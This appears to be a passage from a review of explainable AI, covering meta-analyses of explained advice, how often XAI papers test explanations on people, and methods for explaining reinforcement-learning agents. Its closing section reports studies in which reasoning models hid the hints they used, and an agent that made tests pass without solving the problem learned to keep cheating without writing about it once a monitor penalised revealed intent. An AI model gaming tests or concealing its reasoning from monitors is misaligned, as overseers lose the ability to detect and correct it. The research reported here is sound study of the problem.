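The most recent meta-analysis combines 33 studies from 27 articles. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, included only classification tasks with right and wrong answers, and left out studies in which people predicted the model. The analysis uses Hedges' *g*, which measures a difference between groups in units of the spread between individuals:

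*g* = *J* × (*M*₁ − *M*₂) / *s*.

*M*₁ and *M*₂ are the groups' average scores, *s* is their pooled standard deviation, and *J* is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects for small samples. If loan officers' scores have a standard deviation of 10 correct decisions out of 100, a *g* of 0.5 means about five more correct decisions on average.

AI advice with explanations had an effect of 0.52 compared with no help, based on 4,589 people, but this includes the benefit of the advice itself. Compared with the same kind of advice without explanations, the effect was only 0.09 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16), based on 7,706 people. For the loan officers, that would be about one extra correct decision in 100.

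Even this estimate may be too high. The effect was 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, where it was not statistically significant. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The pooled evidence therefore supports giving people accurate advice much more strongly than it supports explaining that advice.

Explanations are more clearly linked to trust. Atf and Lewis (2025), in *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, analysed 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between explainability and trust. Higher trust without better decisions is consistent with the over-reliance table, although the two meta-analyses cover different studies and use different measures.

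*Beyond AI advice* (2026) compared explained advice with a method in which a person and an AI judge each case separately, and a second person decides if they disagree. The comparison covered 16 conditions and 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people. The method was more accurate than explained advice in 11 conditions, about equally accurate in two and less accurate in three. Those three all involved fake hotel reviews, which people alone judged barely better than chance, so the second person was poor at settling disagreements. The method also requires a second person's time whenever the first disagrees with the AI.

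### What could explain the null results

These findings need not mean that explanation is useless. The explanations may have been poor, the tasks may not have needed any, or the researchers may have tested the wrong people. Each possibility predicts something different:

| Possible reason for no benefit | What researchers should find if it is correct |
|---|---|
| The explanations were poor | A knowledgeable colleague's explanation helps the same people on the same cases |
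| The task did not need explanation | Even an ideal user could not decide better with the explanation |
| The participants were the wrong users | The same explanation helps specialists, or people with more practice |

Bansal and colleagues made the first comparison, and expert explanations brought no significant gain. Haag's data also provide little evidence that some methods work much better than others. After removing five unusual results, Haag estimated that only 15 per cent of the remaining variation between results reflected real differences rather than chance. The analysis covered feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, so a new kind of explanation might do better.

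The second possibility has stronger support. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how well an ideal decision-maker could do using only people's unaided judgements, and how much better it could do if it also had the explanation. If the two scores are nearly equal, the explanation can add almost nothing. This happened in a study of sentiment in text, the kind of task Bansal and colleagues set with reviews. Most people can tell unaided whether a reviewer liked a beer. In a study of deceptive text, by contrast, all three types of explanation reliably improved people's decisions. The null results on reviews are therefore weak evidence about cases of incompleteness, in which people need the system's reasons because they can't easily check its answer.

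On the third possibility, the glaucoma study suggests that expertise alone is not enough, but it covers one profession and one task. Researchers have tested practice less. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a reanalysis of 74 studies of people working with AI, found only ten that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. A loan officer who never learns which borrowers repaid has little chance to find out which explanations to trust. Feedback doesn't guarantee a benefit, since Bansal and colleagues told participants after every review whether they had been right. But their participants spent about 13 minutes on the experiment, while a loan officer may use the same system for years.

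## How often researchers test explanations, and how practitioners use them

Haag's meta-analysis drew on 27 of the many thousands of articles on explainable AI. Most papers in the field report no experiment with people. Estimates of the share that do range from fewer than one in a hundred to almost one in four, mainly because researchers counted different papers and examined them more or less closely.

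### A search of 18,254 papers

The lowest estimate comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. Working with a professional librarian, they searched Scopus, a database of research papers and preprints, for titles and abstracts that contained "XAI", or that had a word such as "explainable", "interpretable" or "transparent" close to "AI" or "machine learning". They found 18,254 papers, and a second search, for terms that suggest testing with people, reduced these to 253. The researchers read the 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found a study with human participants in 128, or 0.7 per cent of the original 18,254.

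This figure is a minimum, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers. The second search required the title or abstract to contain a word such as "user" or "human" just before one such as "test", "evaluation", "feedback" or "interview". The list did not include "study", so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study with 200 participants". It would also have missed any paper that described its experiment only in the main text.

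Suh and colleagues reply that even a tenfold error would raise the share to only 7 per cent. But the search left out the phrase "user study", so it could quite possibly have found only one in 16 of the papers that contain a study with people. The true share would then be 11 per cent, or about 2,000 of the 18,254 papers.

Their reading of the 253 papers is more informative. Of the 237 on topic, 109 had no human evaluation, although their titles or abstracts contained the search terms. Some described their method as explainable by design, and others compared the method's output with human-written labels. However, the search terms included "human feedback", which can also describe how a model was trained, so some of the 109 may not have claimed to include a human evaluation.

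The 128 studies also varied in quality. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many only asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether the explanation was explainable, or compared it with one that had grammatical errors or flawed logic. Since people can be equally satisfied with useful and empty explanations, such studies provide little evidence that participants understood.

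### Counts based on whole papers

To support their call for better foundations, Moshkovitz and colleagues reviewed 617 papers from three leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR. They give the years as 2023 and 2024, although their detailed results also list ICLR 2025. Of these papers, 77 per cent proposed a new method and 11 per cent formally defined interpretability or explainability. Some 56 per cent claimed to test faithfulness, but only 11 per cent claimed to have conducted a user study.

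Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model, coded the papers by answering 20 yes-or-no questions about what each one claimed. The researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with the model on 22 of them (88 per cent). With so few checks, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 96 per cent. The checks were spread over all 20 questions, so probably only one or two concerned user studies. Errors on that question matter because user studies are rare. If the model answered it wrongly 12 per cent of the time, it would report user studies in about 12 per cent of papers even if there were none. The real error rate is probably lower, since it is easier to tell whether a paper reports a user study than, for instance, whether it is mainly about theory.

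For the review that produced their twelve properties, Nauta and colleagues read 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at 12 major conferences between 2014 and 2020. Of these papers, 22 per cent included a user study, but only 23 per cent of those studies involved domain experts, so about one paper in 20 reached the application-grounded level. Over the period, quantitative tests became slightly more common and papers that offered only a few convincing examples became rarer, but the share with a user study stayed at around 20 per cent.

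The figure for reinforcement learning is similar. In *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Saulières (2026) found user studies in 55 of 238 papers, or 23 per cent. Only the same number compared their explanations with those of other methods for reinforcement learning. Saulières collected the papers from 12 earlier surveys, the works they led to, and searches of Google Scholar. One of those surveys, by Wells and Bednarz, found no user testing in 17 of 25 papers.

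*Explainable AI* (Miller, Howe and Sonenberg, 2017) has the oldest and smallest of these counts. It examined 23 articles that researchers in the field had suggested as related work for a reading list on the website of a workshop that year. Miller and colleagues excluded one article and judged 17 of the rest to be on topic. Four of the 17 used data from human behavioural studies in their evaluation, ten did not, and three were reviews or position papers with nothing to evaluate. Suh and colleagues wrongly describe the articles as papers published at the workshop and wrongly say that none included empirical testing.

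| Count | Papers examined | How the researchers identified studies with people | Share with a study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | 18,254 from a general database | Searched titles and abstracts, then read 253 papers | 0.7% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 617 from three machine-learning conferences | Asked a language model about each paper | 11% |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 79 from a computer-vision conference, 2025 | Asked a language model about each paper | 19% |
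| Moshkovitz and colleagues | 108 from a language-processing conference, 2025 | Asked a language model about each paper | 20% |
| Nauta and colleagues | 312 that introduced a method at 12 conferences | Read the main text of each paper | 22% |
| Saulières | 238 on reinforcement learning | Reviewed each paper | 23% |
| Miller and colleagues | 17 from a reading list | Reviewed each paper | 24% |

Every count based on more than the abstract gives between 11 and 24 per cent. Search terms do not explain the whole gap between these figures and 0.7 per cent, because the database also covers many more kinds of paper. Some only apply an existing method to new data, which may give researchers less reason to test it on people.

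The table also doesn't show that user studies became rarer after 2020. Nauta and colleagues counted only papers that introduced a method, and they included vision and language conferences, where Moshkovitz and colleagues later found shares of about 20 per cent. Neither team covered the main human-computer interaction conferences, where user studies are more common.

### What practitioners report

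Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed people who had used explanation methods in a recent project. Of 43 respondents, they analysed the 34 who had used post-hoc methods and left out the nine who had worked only with interpretable models. About 71 per cent of the 34 worked at universities and 18 per cent in industry, so the survey describes researchers better than it describes companies.

To check that their explanations were correct, 44.1 per cent of respondents said they had compared them with expert knowledge, 35.3 per cent had used a quantitative metric and 11.8 per cent had run a user study. Another 23.5 per cent had not checked at all, and most of these assumed that the explanations were correct because they matched expectations. As the pneumonia case showed, agreement with experts is a poor test of faithfulness. One of the two most common difficulties, reported by 44.1 per cent, was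 not knowing how to check the quality of an explanation. Respondents had more often chosen a method because it was easy to implement (52.9 per cent) or popular (47.1 per cent) than because rigorous research supported it (29.4 per cent).

Even so, 44.1 per cent said the explanations had helped significantly and 32.4 per cent said moderately. Only one person said they had not helped at all. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who found explanations useful may have been more willing to answer. The survey had 34 respondents, so each person accounts for about three percentage points.

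An earlier experiment by Kaur, Nori and colleagues, *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), gives another reason for caution. They gave 11 data scientists at a large technology company a model that predicted people's incomes, along with charts that explained it. Some used SHAP, and others used an additive model. The researchers had built in six common problems. For one, they changed the age of a tenth of the high earners to 38, as can happen when software fills in missing values with the average. The charts showed a sharp peak at that age, but only four of the 11 questioned it. One participant wrote that they were not sure why 38 had such an effect, "but the explanation clearly shows it".

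On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six problems. They rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools because they were publicly available and widely used, and some used the charts to explain away results that should have worried them.

Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and showed about half of them charts with the variable names rearranged, so that the least important variables appeared to be the most important. Those who saw the altered charts were less confident that the model was reasonable, but no less willing to deploy it. About two thirds of all respondents rated it ready to deploy. People who saw the additive model's charts read them more accurately than those who saw SHAP's. The data scientists had not built the model and could not ask colleagues about the data, so they might catch more problems in their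 own work. Still, the experiment shows that people can feel well informed by a chart they have misread, which weakens the evidence from surveys that ask whether explanations helped.

This study tested explanations on more than 200 people, but it would not have counted towards the 0.7 per cent because its title and abstract match neither of the searches by Suh and colleagues.

### Explanations in deployed systems

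For *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues (2019) interviewed about 50 people at roughly 30 organisations. About 30 of the interviewees discussed how their organisations had used explanations. Most of the explanations went to the engineers who built the models and helped them find faults before release. The people affected by the models' decisions seldom saw an explanation. Interviewees most often mentioned feature importance, usually as Shapley values, and none had deployed a global explanation.

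Bhatt and colleagues list eight systems and the criterion each organisation used to compare explanations. All eight criteria are formal measures. One organisation showed loan officers how important each feature was in a prediction of repayment, and judged these explanations by completeness, which requires the features' contributions to add up to the right total. The impossibility theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues shows that completeness does not guarantee that loan officers will draw the right conclusions.

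Interviewees gave several reasons for not showing explanations to the public. The explanations often conflicted with experts' understanding, sometimes because the model had learned a spurious correlation. Some took too long to compute, and some could have leaked private information from the training data. Most of the organisations that had used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit body concerned with good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanation than other organisations are.

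The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024) reports a more recent survey, which the Bank ran with the Financial Conduct Authority. Of the 118 firms that responded, 75 per cent used AI, and 81 per cent of those used some explanation method. The most popular methods were feature importance (72 per cent) and Shapley values (64 per cent), the same approaches that Bhatt and colleagues had found five years earlier. More than half of the firms used at least three methods.

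Explanation had become routine in this industry, but the Bank of England's survey did not ask firms whether they had tested their explanations, or whether the staff who received them made better decisions. Using several explanation methods does not test them, because methods often disagree and similar ones may share the same faults. Of the firms that used AI or planned to, 46 per cent said they only partly understood the AI they used, and 34 per cent said they understood it completely. The Bank attributed the partial understanding largely to models bought from other companies. In 2026 it announced a fourth edition of the survey for that year.

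### Whether low counts show a failure

A low share of user studies doesn't by itself show that researchers are skipping tests they should run. Doshi-Velez and Kim's rule is that an evaluation should match the claim, so a paper that offers a faster way to calculate Shapley values can properly stop at a functionally-grounded test. Miller and colleagues wanted more experiments with people but did not ask for one in every paper, and they accepted tests without people as valid, especially for methods at an early stage. In the count by Moshkovitz and colleagues, 19 per cent of papers were mainly about mechanistic interpretability, and many of these may not claim any benefit to users.

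Nauta and colleagues collected further arguments for testing explanations without people. User studies can favour simple explanations that match what participants expect, and so penalise methods that describe the network more accurately. Running these studies too early can also discourage work on promising ideas.

To know whether researchers are leaving their claims untested, we would need to count the papers that claim to help people and how many of those tested the claim. Suppose that 10 of 100 papers contain a user study. If only those 10 claim that their explanations help users, every such claim has been tested. If another 50 papers make the same claim, those 50 have not tested it. The table would show 10 per cent in both cases. None of the counts separates the papers that make this claim from those that don't. Suh and colleagues came closest with their 237 papers, but they selected these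 for words about testing or feedback, not for claiming to help users.

Nauta and colleagues found clearer evidence of a problem. A third of the papers they reviewed evaluated their explanations only with examples, which the researchers could have chosen because they looked convincing. A few good examples can't show that a method is usually faithful, let alone that it helps people. Some of these papers also offered mathematical arguments or relied on the model being simple enough to understand.

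Saulières holds the stricter view that every method for explaining reinforcement-learning agents should have at least a user study, because people use the explanations. That requirement is too demanding for a paper that claims only to have found a small decision tree that chooses the same actions as a neural network, since researchers can check that claim by comparing the actions. The requirement is reasonable if the paper also claims that the tree will help an operator predict what the agent will do next.

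## Ways of explaining a reinforcement-learning agent

The example of the lost hikers showed that nobody can label a search drone's turn as right or wrong on its own. To judge the turn, a person needs to know what the drone was likely to do next and what reward it could expect.

People also have different questions about an agent. A pilot may want to know why a drone turned left, a manager how it behaves near cliffs, and an engineer when during training it picked up an odd habit. Saulières sorts methods by whether they explain a whole policy, one sequence of events or one action. In *A Survey on Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Qing, Liu and colleagues (2022) found no standard definition of the field or standard way to evaluate its methods.

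### States, actions, rewards and values

The agent's state is written *s*, its action *a* and the reward that follows *r*. The next state may depend partly on chance. The drone's state might consist of its position, battery level and camera image. Its actions are the directions it can fly in, and its rewards are points for finding the hiker and penalties for damage. The policy, written *π*, may give a single action for each state or a probability for each action in that state.

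The action value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the total reward to expect if the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and follows its policy from then on:

*Q*(*s*, *a*) = E[*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …].

E stands for the average over everything that depends on chance. The discount factor *γ*, which is between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. If *γ* is 0.9 and a move leads to rewards of −1, −1 and 10, its value is −1 − 0.9 + 8.1 = 6.2.

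Many agents use a neural network to estimate *Q* and choose the action with the highest estimate. Each estimate is a single number, so it doesn't show which rewards it includes or which parts of the state affected it.

### Saliency maps and the stories told from them

Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made saliency maps for agents that had learned video games from the pixels on the screen. Their program blurs a small patch of the current frame, runs the network again and calculates

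*S* = ½ ‖*u*(*I*) − *u*(*I*′)‖²,

where *I* is the original frame, *I*′ the blurred one, and *u* the list of scores that the network gives to the possible actions. The program repeats this across the frame and colours each patch by its result. The researchers blurred patches because covering them with a grey square would add edges that the network might react to. They made a second map from the network's estimate of future reward.

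One agent beat the built-in opponent at Pong more than 95 per cent of the time, often with a shot the opponent could not return. After watching it play, the researchers thought it lured the opponent to the bottom of the screen and then aimed at the top. The maps showed that, as the agent set up the shot, its output depended on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. The researchers concluded that it had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this predictable opponent.

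Such conclusions go beyond what a saliency map shows, and researchers seldom test them. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, collected 46 claims about agents from 11 papers that used saliency maps as evidence. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour, and only three came with further experimental evidence.

Atrey and colleagues tested a popular claim that agents learn to aim at tunnels in Breakout, a game in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. Strong agents cut a tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it. The tunnel is often bright in saliency maps, which suggests that the agent has learned to aim at it. The test used a version of the game in which any object could be moved. An agent that aims at tunnels should respond to a tunnel anywhere in the wall, but the tunnel became less salient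 when the bricks were shifted to the left and more salient when they were shifted to the right. Moving the ball and paddle to the left as well did not restore the original pattern.

The researchers ran two more tests on Amidar, a maze game. Enemies close to the player had looked more salient than distant ones, which suggested that the agent was watching for them. Over 1,000 frames, the correlation between distance and salience was weak at best, and its direction differed between enemies. Moving the enemies had almost no effect. The on-screen score was also salient. When the researchers replaced it with random numbers, the agent played worse, but the score remained about as salient as before.

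The Amidar map therefore correctly marked the score as important, but it could not show how the agent used the score. The Breakout map may be accurate too, since an agent that had learned a habit for one part of the screen would produce the same pattern. In both cases, people's interpretation of the map is in doubt. Atrey and colleagues tested only three hypotheses on two games, so they can't say how many of the 46 claims are false. They recommend using saliency maps to find hypotheses and experiments to test them.

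Agents also complicate the faithfulness tests used on image classifiers. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, compared five methods on 1,000 states from each of four games. When they randomised the network's output layer, the blurring method's maps changed less than those of a similar method that covers patches. This counts against blurring, because a faithful map should change when the network does. In another test, they obscured the whole frame and then uncovered about 1.2 per cent of the pixels at a time, starting with those the map ranked highest. If the map is good, this should quickly restore the agent's original output.

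However, an action value combines the value of the situation with the advantage of that action. If the drone is about to hit a cliff, *Q*(*s*, *a*) is low for every action. The cliff explains why the situation is bad, but not necessarily why the drone turns left. Huber and colleagues therefore measured separately how well each map captured these two parts for the chosen action. The methods performed quite differently on the two, so a map that shows why the agent expects a low score may be a poor guide to why it chose one move over another.

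### Splitting the expected reward

Reward decomposition shows what the agent expects to gain and lose from each action. Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues, in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, a paper that Doshi-Velez co-wrote, divide the reward into types that people can understand and train the agent to estimate each type separately. The action value is the sum of these estimates:

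*Q*(*s*, *a*) = Σ *Q*_c(*s*, *a*), added over the reward types *c*.

Suppose the drone can fly through a canyon or over a ridge:

| Action | Gain from finding the hiker | Damage | *Q*(*s*, *a*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: canyon | 8 | −5 | 3 |
| B: ridge | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Difference | +5 | −4 | +1 |

The drone chooses the canyon over the ridge because the canyon offers 5 more points of expected gain for 4 more points of expected damage, a margin of 1. An operator may consider this a bad trade and ask the designer to change the rewards. If the penalty for damage were more than a quarter higher and the drone's later behaviour stayed the same, it would choose the ridge.

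With ten or more reward types, the full comparison becomes hard to read. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten it by listing the largest advantages first and stopping once they outweigh all the disadvantages combined. Suppose one route is better than another by 3 points for finding the hiker, 3 for battery use and 1 for speed, but worse by 4 for damage and 1 for noise. The disadvantages total 5, so the first two advantages are enough. Both are necessary because neither outweighs damage by itself. The short explanation includes damage to show this, and leaves out speed and noise.

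The components can mislead if each is trained as if it alone will choose all later actions, as in an earlier method called HRA. Juozapaitis and colleagues tried HRA in a small grid containing gold, treasure, cliffs and a monster. Directly below the treasure, the agent kept walking into a wall until the game ended. The gold component valued this move as if the agent would fetch the gold next, while the treasure component valued it as if the agent would still collect the treasure. These plans were incompatible, but adding their values made hitting the wall look better than taking the treasure.

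Their method first finds the action with the highest total and then updates every component for that action. They proved that the components converge to the correct values when the problem is small enough to list every state and action in a table. The grid was small enough to calculate the true values, and the error relative to them fell to almost zero with their method but remained large with HRA.

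HRA can still learn good policies, and Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) used it for the agents they showed to users in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Such an agent chooses its action by adding up the components, so they describe the choice correctly. But they may be wrong about what will happen afterwards, and an operator is likely to read them as predictions of that.

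Decomposition also depends on having a reward with meaningful parts. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) uses a strategy game in which damage to enemies can be separated from damage to allies. A chess agent rewarded only for winning has no such parts, but its action values can still be divided by time, as in *Explaining an Agent's Future Beliefs through Temporally Decomposing Future Reward Estimators* (2024). For the drone move worth 6.2, this would show small losses in the first two steps and a gain of 8.1 in the third, so the operator could see when the drone predicts it will find the hiker. *TalkToAgent* (2025) describes a system that offers both kinds of division and uses a language model to rewrite the reward function's code as separate parts.

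### Choosing moments that represent a policy

Nobody can watch an agent in every possible state, so a policy summary shows a few selected moments, usually as short videos. One way to select them is the HIGHLIGHTS method, which Amir and Amir introduced in 2018. It records the agent at work and scores each state by the gap between its best and worst actions:

*I*(*s*) = max *Q*(*s*, *a*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*), taken over the actions *a*.

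In open country, the drone's three possible actions might be worth 6.0, 5.9 and 5.8, a gap of only 0.2. At the mouth of a canyon they might be worth 6.0, 5.9 and −9.0, a gap of 15. The summary would show the canyon, where a wrong move would do much more harm.

The gap does not always identify a difficult choice, because at the canyon two of the three actions are almost equally good. For a version of Pac-Man, Septon and colleagues instead used the gap between the best action and the second best. That gap would be 0.1 in both of the drone's situations. They also used a variant that leaves out states too similar to those already chosen.

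This variety made a difference when Huber and colleagues needed ten states that would rank the settings of a saliency method in the same order as 1,000 states did. States chosen by HIGHLIGHTS reproduced that order less well than random states when they were allowed to be similar, and best when they had to be very different. A summary also reflects the agent's errors. If the drone has never learned that power lines are dangerous, its action values in states near them will be close together, and the summary may leave those states out.

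### "Why not B?"

People who ask why the drone chose the canyon often want to know why it chose the canyon rather than the ridge, as Miller's account of contrastive explanation would predict. They may want to know what would have happened on the ridge. Comparing the expected rewards of the two routes partly answers this, but it doesn't describe the steps by which the ridge would have led to a worse result.

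Prashan Madumal, Tim Miller and colleagues proposed using a causal model for this. A designer draws a diagram of which variables affect which others, and the system learns the strength of each link from the agent's experience. For the drone, flying through the canyon might shorten the route, which saves battery and leaves more time to search. The system follows the links from each action to the reward and explains how the two chains differ. If the designer's diagram omits the link between wind and damage, the explanation will omit it too. *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020) points out that some contrastive explanations of agents are not based on a causal model.

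The user may instead want to know what would have made the drone choose the ridge. A counterfactual explanation gives a similar state in which the agent acts differently, for example one with stronger wind in the canyon. A similar application is enough for the bank's loan model, but a similar state may not be enough for an agent, because two states can have similar features even though no realistic series of events leads from one to the other.

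*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic, 2026) compares four ways of finding states in which an agent would choose a different action. GANterfactual-RL trains a neural network to turn a state that leads to one action into a state that leads to another. The other three are versions of RACCER, which searches for states that the agent could reach in a few steps, by a route it would probably take, and with little dependence on chance. The Advance version looks for future events that would change the decision, and the Rewind version looks for a different past that would have changed it.

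They tested the methods on an agent that moves bicycles between five stations in a simulated bike-sharing system. The agent loses 100 points for each missing bike and 0.01 for each bike it moves. All four methods found an explanation for 99 of the 100 states tested:

| Method | Time per explanation | Explanations that describe a possible situation |
|---|---|---|
| GANterfactual-RL | Under a millisecond | 82% |
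| RACCER | 191 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER-Advance | 35 seconds | 100% |
| RACCER-Rewind | 71 seconds | 100% |

Nearly a fifth of GANterfactual-RL's explanations were impossible because they broke rules such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. An operator who needs an answer at once would have to accept these errors or have a program filter them out, which is easy for basic capacity rules. GANterfactual-RL also took more than half a day to train beforehand. The comparison doesn't show which explanations would help an operator run the system.

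### Turning a network into a readable policy

Researchers can train a decision tree or short program to imitate a network, which is called distillation, instead of explaining the network's actions one by one. The simplest version records the states the network visits and the actions it takes, then fits a tree to these examples. But the tree will make some mistakes, and a drone controlled by it may drift into states the network never visited. The DAgger method therefore lets the tree control the drone, finds the action the network would have taken in each state the drone reaches, adds these states and actions to the examples, and fits the tree again.

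Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, used such methods to produce about 40,000 small policies. DAgger gave better results than simple copying. The small policies almost always matched the original network on simple control tasks, but on average they performed worse than it on simulated robots and Atari games. None solved Seaquest, whose state the researchers described with 180 numbers.

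Kohler and colleagues found that on some tasks, such as landing a simulated spacecraft, policies could become simpler up to a point without losing reward. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports programs that match the networks they imitate and that people can edit.

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, show how much the result depends on the agent and the type of model. They distilled three spacecraft-landing agents, each trained with a different algorithm, and measured the reward that each copy earned as a percentage of the original agent's:

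| Original agent's algorithm | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 81.8% | 99.1% | −258.1% |
| A2C | 55.0% | 44.9% | −598.8% |
| DQN | 45.6% | 198.4% | −1,471.0% |

Logistic regression gives every action a score and chooses the highest. Linear regression does badly because it predicts the action's number and rounds it. If the evidence is split between actions 1 and 3, it may choose action 2, even though the numbers are only labels.

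The DQN results also show why agreement with the original agent is an incomplete test. The tree chose the same action as the agent in 78 per cent of states and logistic regression in 73 per cent, yet logistic regression earned more than four times as much reward. A few wrong actions just before landing can matter more than hundreds in mid-air. A copy that earns twice the original's reward must also behave differently in ways that affect reward, so it may describe the agent poorly even if it would be a good replacement.

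These two uses of a distilled tree require different evidence. If the tree replaces the network, people can read the rules that control the drone, but the drone may earn less reward. If the network keeps control and the tree only explains it, no reward is lost, but the tree may predict the wrong next action. High agreement between the tree and the network can also be trivial. One of the Pac-Man agents that Qian and colleagues distilled took the same action throughout, so every copy matched it perfectly.

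People can understand a tree's decisions only if they also understand its inputs. The trees for Pac-Man test conditions such as whether feature 13 is at most 0.81, where feature 13 is a number that a neural network computes from the screen. A person can follow the branches without learning whether the agent is avoiding a ghost. The landing policies use speed, angle and contact with the ground, which an engineer can understand.

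### Scoring explanations of agents without people

Researchers have started to build standard tests for these methods. Xiong, Hu and colleagues, in *XRL-Bench*, compare methods that rank the features of a state by importance. Two of their measures replace features with zeros and record how often the agent still chooses the same action. It should do so rarely when the important features are missing and often when the unimportant ones are. Two others add a little random noise to the chosen features and measure the average change in the agent's output:

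E|*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′)|,

where *x* is the original state and *x*′ the noisy one. The change should be large for important features and small for unimportant ones. The fifth measure tests stability, by finding the largest change in an explanation relative to a small change in the state. These are the results of three methods on the landing task:

| Method | Same action without important features (lower is better) | Same action without unimportant features (higher is better) | Change from noise in important features (higher is better) | Change from noise in unimportant features (lower is better) |
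|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 |
| SARFA | 0.388 | 0.363 | 4.953 | 5.169 |

TabularSHAP performs best when zeros replace the features, and TabularLIME performs best when noise is added. Xiong and colleagues, who also developed TabularSHAP, attribute its weaker results with noise to the uncertainty that noise introduces. But replacing features with zeros changes the situation instead of hiding information about it. A speed of zero, for example, means that the spacecraft is standing still.

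A case from the same company's games gives more direct evidence that such explanations can help developers. A computer-controlled fighter kept repeating an attack when it should have moved on to a special skill. The explanation showed that the skill was marked unavailable. Engineers traced this to a programming error, and after they fixed it, the fighter learned the combination.

Kohler and colleagues scored policies rather than explanations. They rewrote each policy as a plain sequence of Python instructions, so that no calculation was hidden in a software library, then measured how long the program took to choose an action and how many bytes it occupied. Time is a proxy for how hard it is to work out one action, and size for how hard it is to read the whole policy. These are the two meanings that Lipton had found in simulatability. Trees were faster than neural networks because choosing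 an action uses only one path through the tree, but a small network could occupy fewer bytes than a tree.

To validate these measures, Kohler and colleagues compared them with earlier user studies, which had found trees easier to understand than equations. They recruited no participants, and the earlier studies mostly concerned classifiers. Their time measure agrees with those studies but could still be misleading for particular policies, because multiplying by 30.830 takes a person longer than multiplying by 2 but takes a computer about the same time. Program size could also mislead, since longer, clearer variable names would make a program larger but easier to read.

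Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming*, extract logical rules from an agent's behaviour and calculate how well the rules match its actions. By measuring the distance between the rules at two points in training, they can detect a change of strategy even when the total reward stays the same. This would help the engineer find out when the drone picked up its habit.

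Veronese and colleagues designed their measures to be independent of users, and Xiong and colleagues left people out because results vary with participants' skill. Both choices make comparisons easier to repeat, but neither set of measures has been validated with people in the way Doshi-Velez and Kim ask of a proxy.

### Agents that write out their reasoning

Many recent agents are large language models that write out their reasoning before they act, for instance before they edit a program. This text reads like an explanation of the action, and it can also affect the action, because each word becomes part of the input for the next. Developers train these agents by reinforcement learning, often with a reward that depends only on whether the result is correct. Such a reward gives the model no direct incentive to state its real reasons.

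In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen, Joe Benton and colleagues at Anthropic measured how often models' stated reasoning mentions information that changed their answers. They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note that a professor favoured one answer. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39 per cent. Further reinforcement learning on correct results made the reasoning more faithful at first, but faithfulness levelled off at 28 per cent on one set of questions and 20 per cent on another.

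The researchers also trained models on tasks that offered an illegitimate way to earn reward. The models learned to use it more than 99 per cent of the time, but in five of the six tasks they mentioned it in less than 2 per cent of their reasoning. These percentages apply to models from early 2025 and may not hold for newer ones. The test also covers only reasons that the researchers planted, and a short hint may be easier to use without mentioning it than a plan with many steps.

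Written reasoning can be more revealing on longer tasks. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker, Joost Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied an agent that sometimes cheated on programming tasks by making the tests pass without solving the problem. A second language model caught more cheating when it could read the agent's reasoning than when it saw only the agent's actions. The researchers then penalised the agent during training for reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat. With a strong enough penalty, the agent learned to keep cheating without writing about it.

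## User studies of explanations of reinforcement-learning agents

User studies of explanations are harder to design for agents than for classifiers, because people want to know about an agent's plans as well as its individual choices.

### Questions to ask about an agent

Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, sorted possible measures by purpose. In debugging, developers check an agent before release or investigate a fault afterwards. In teaming, people work alongside the agent. Gyevnar and Towers don't use Doshi-Velez and Kim's tests or DARPA's stages, but their measures can be matched to both:

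| Measure | Example for the search drone | Closest match in Doshi-Velez and Kim | DARPA's stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Which way will it turn at the canyon? | Forward simulation | Mental model |
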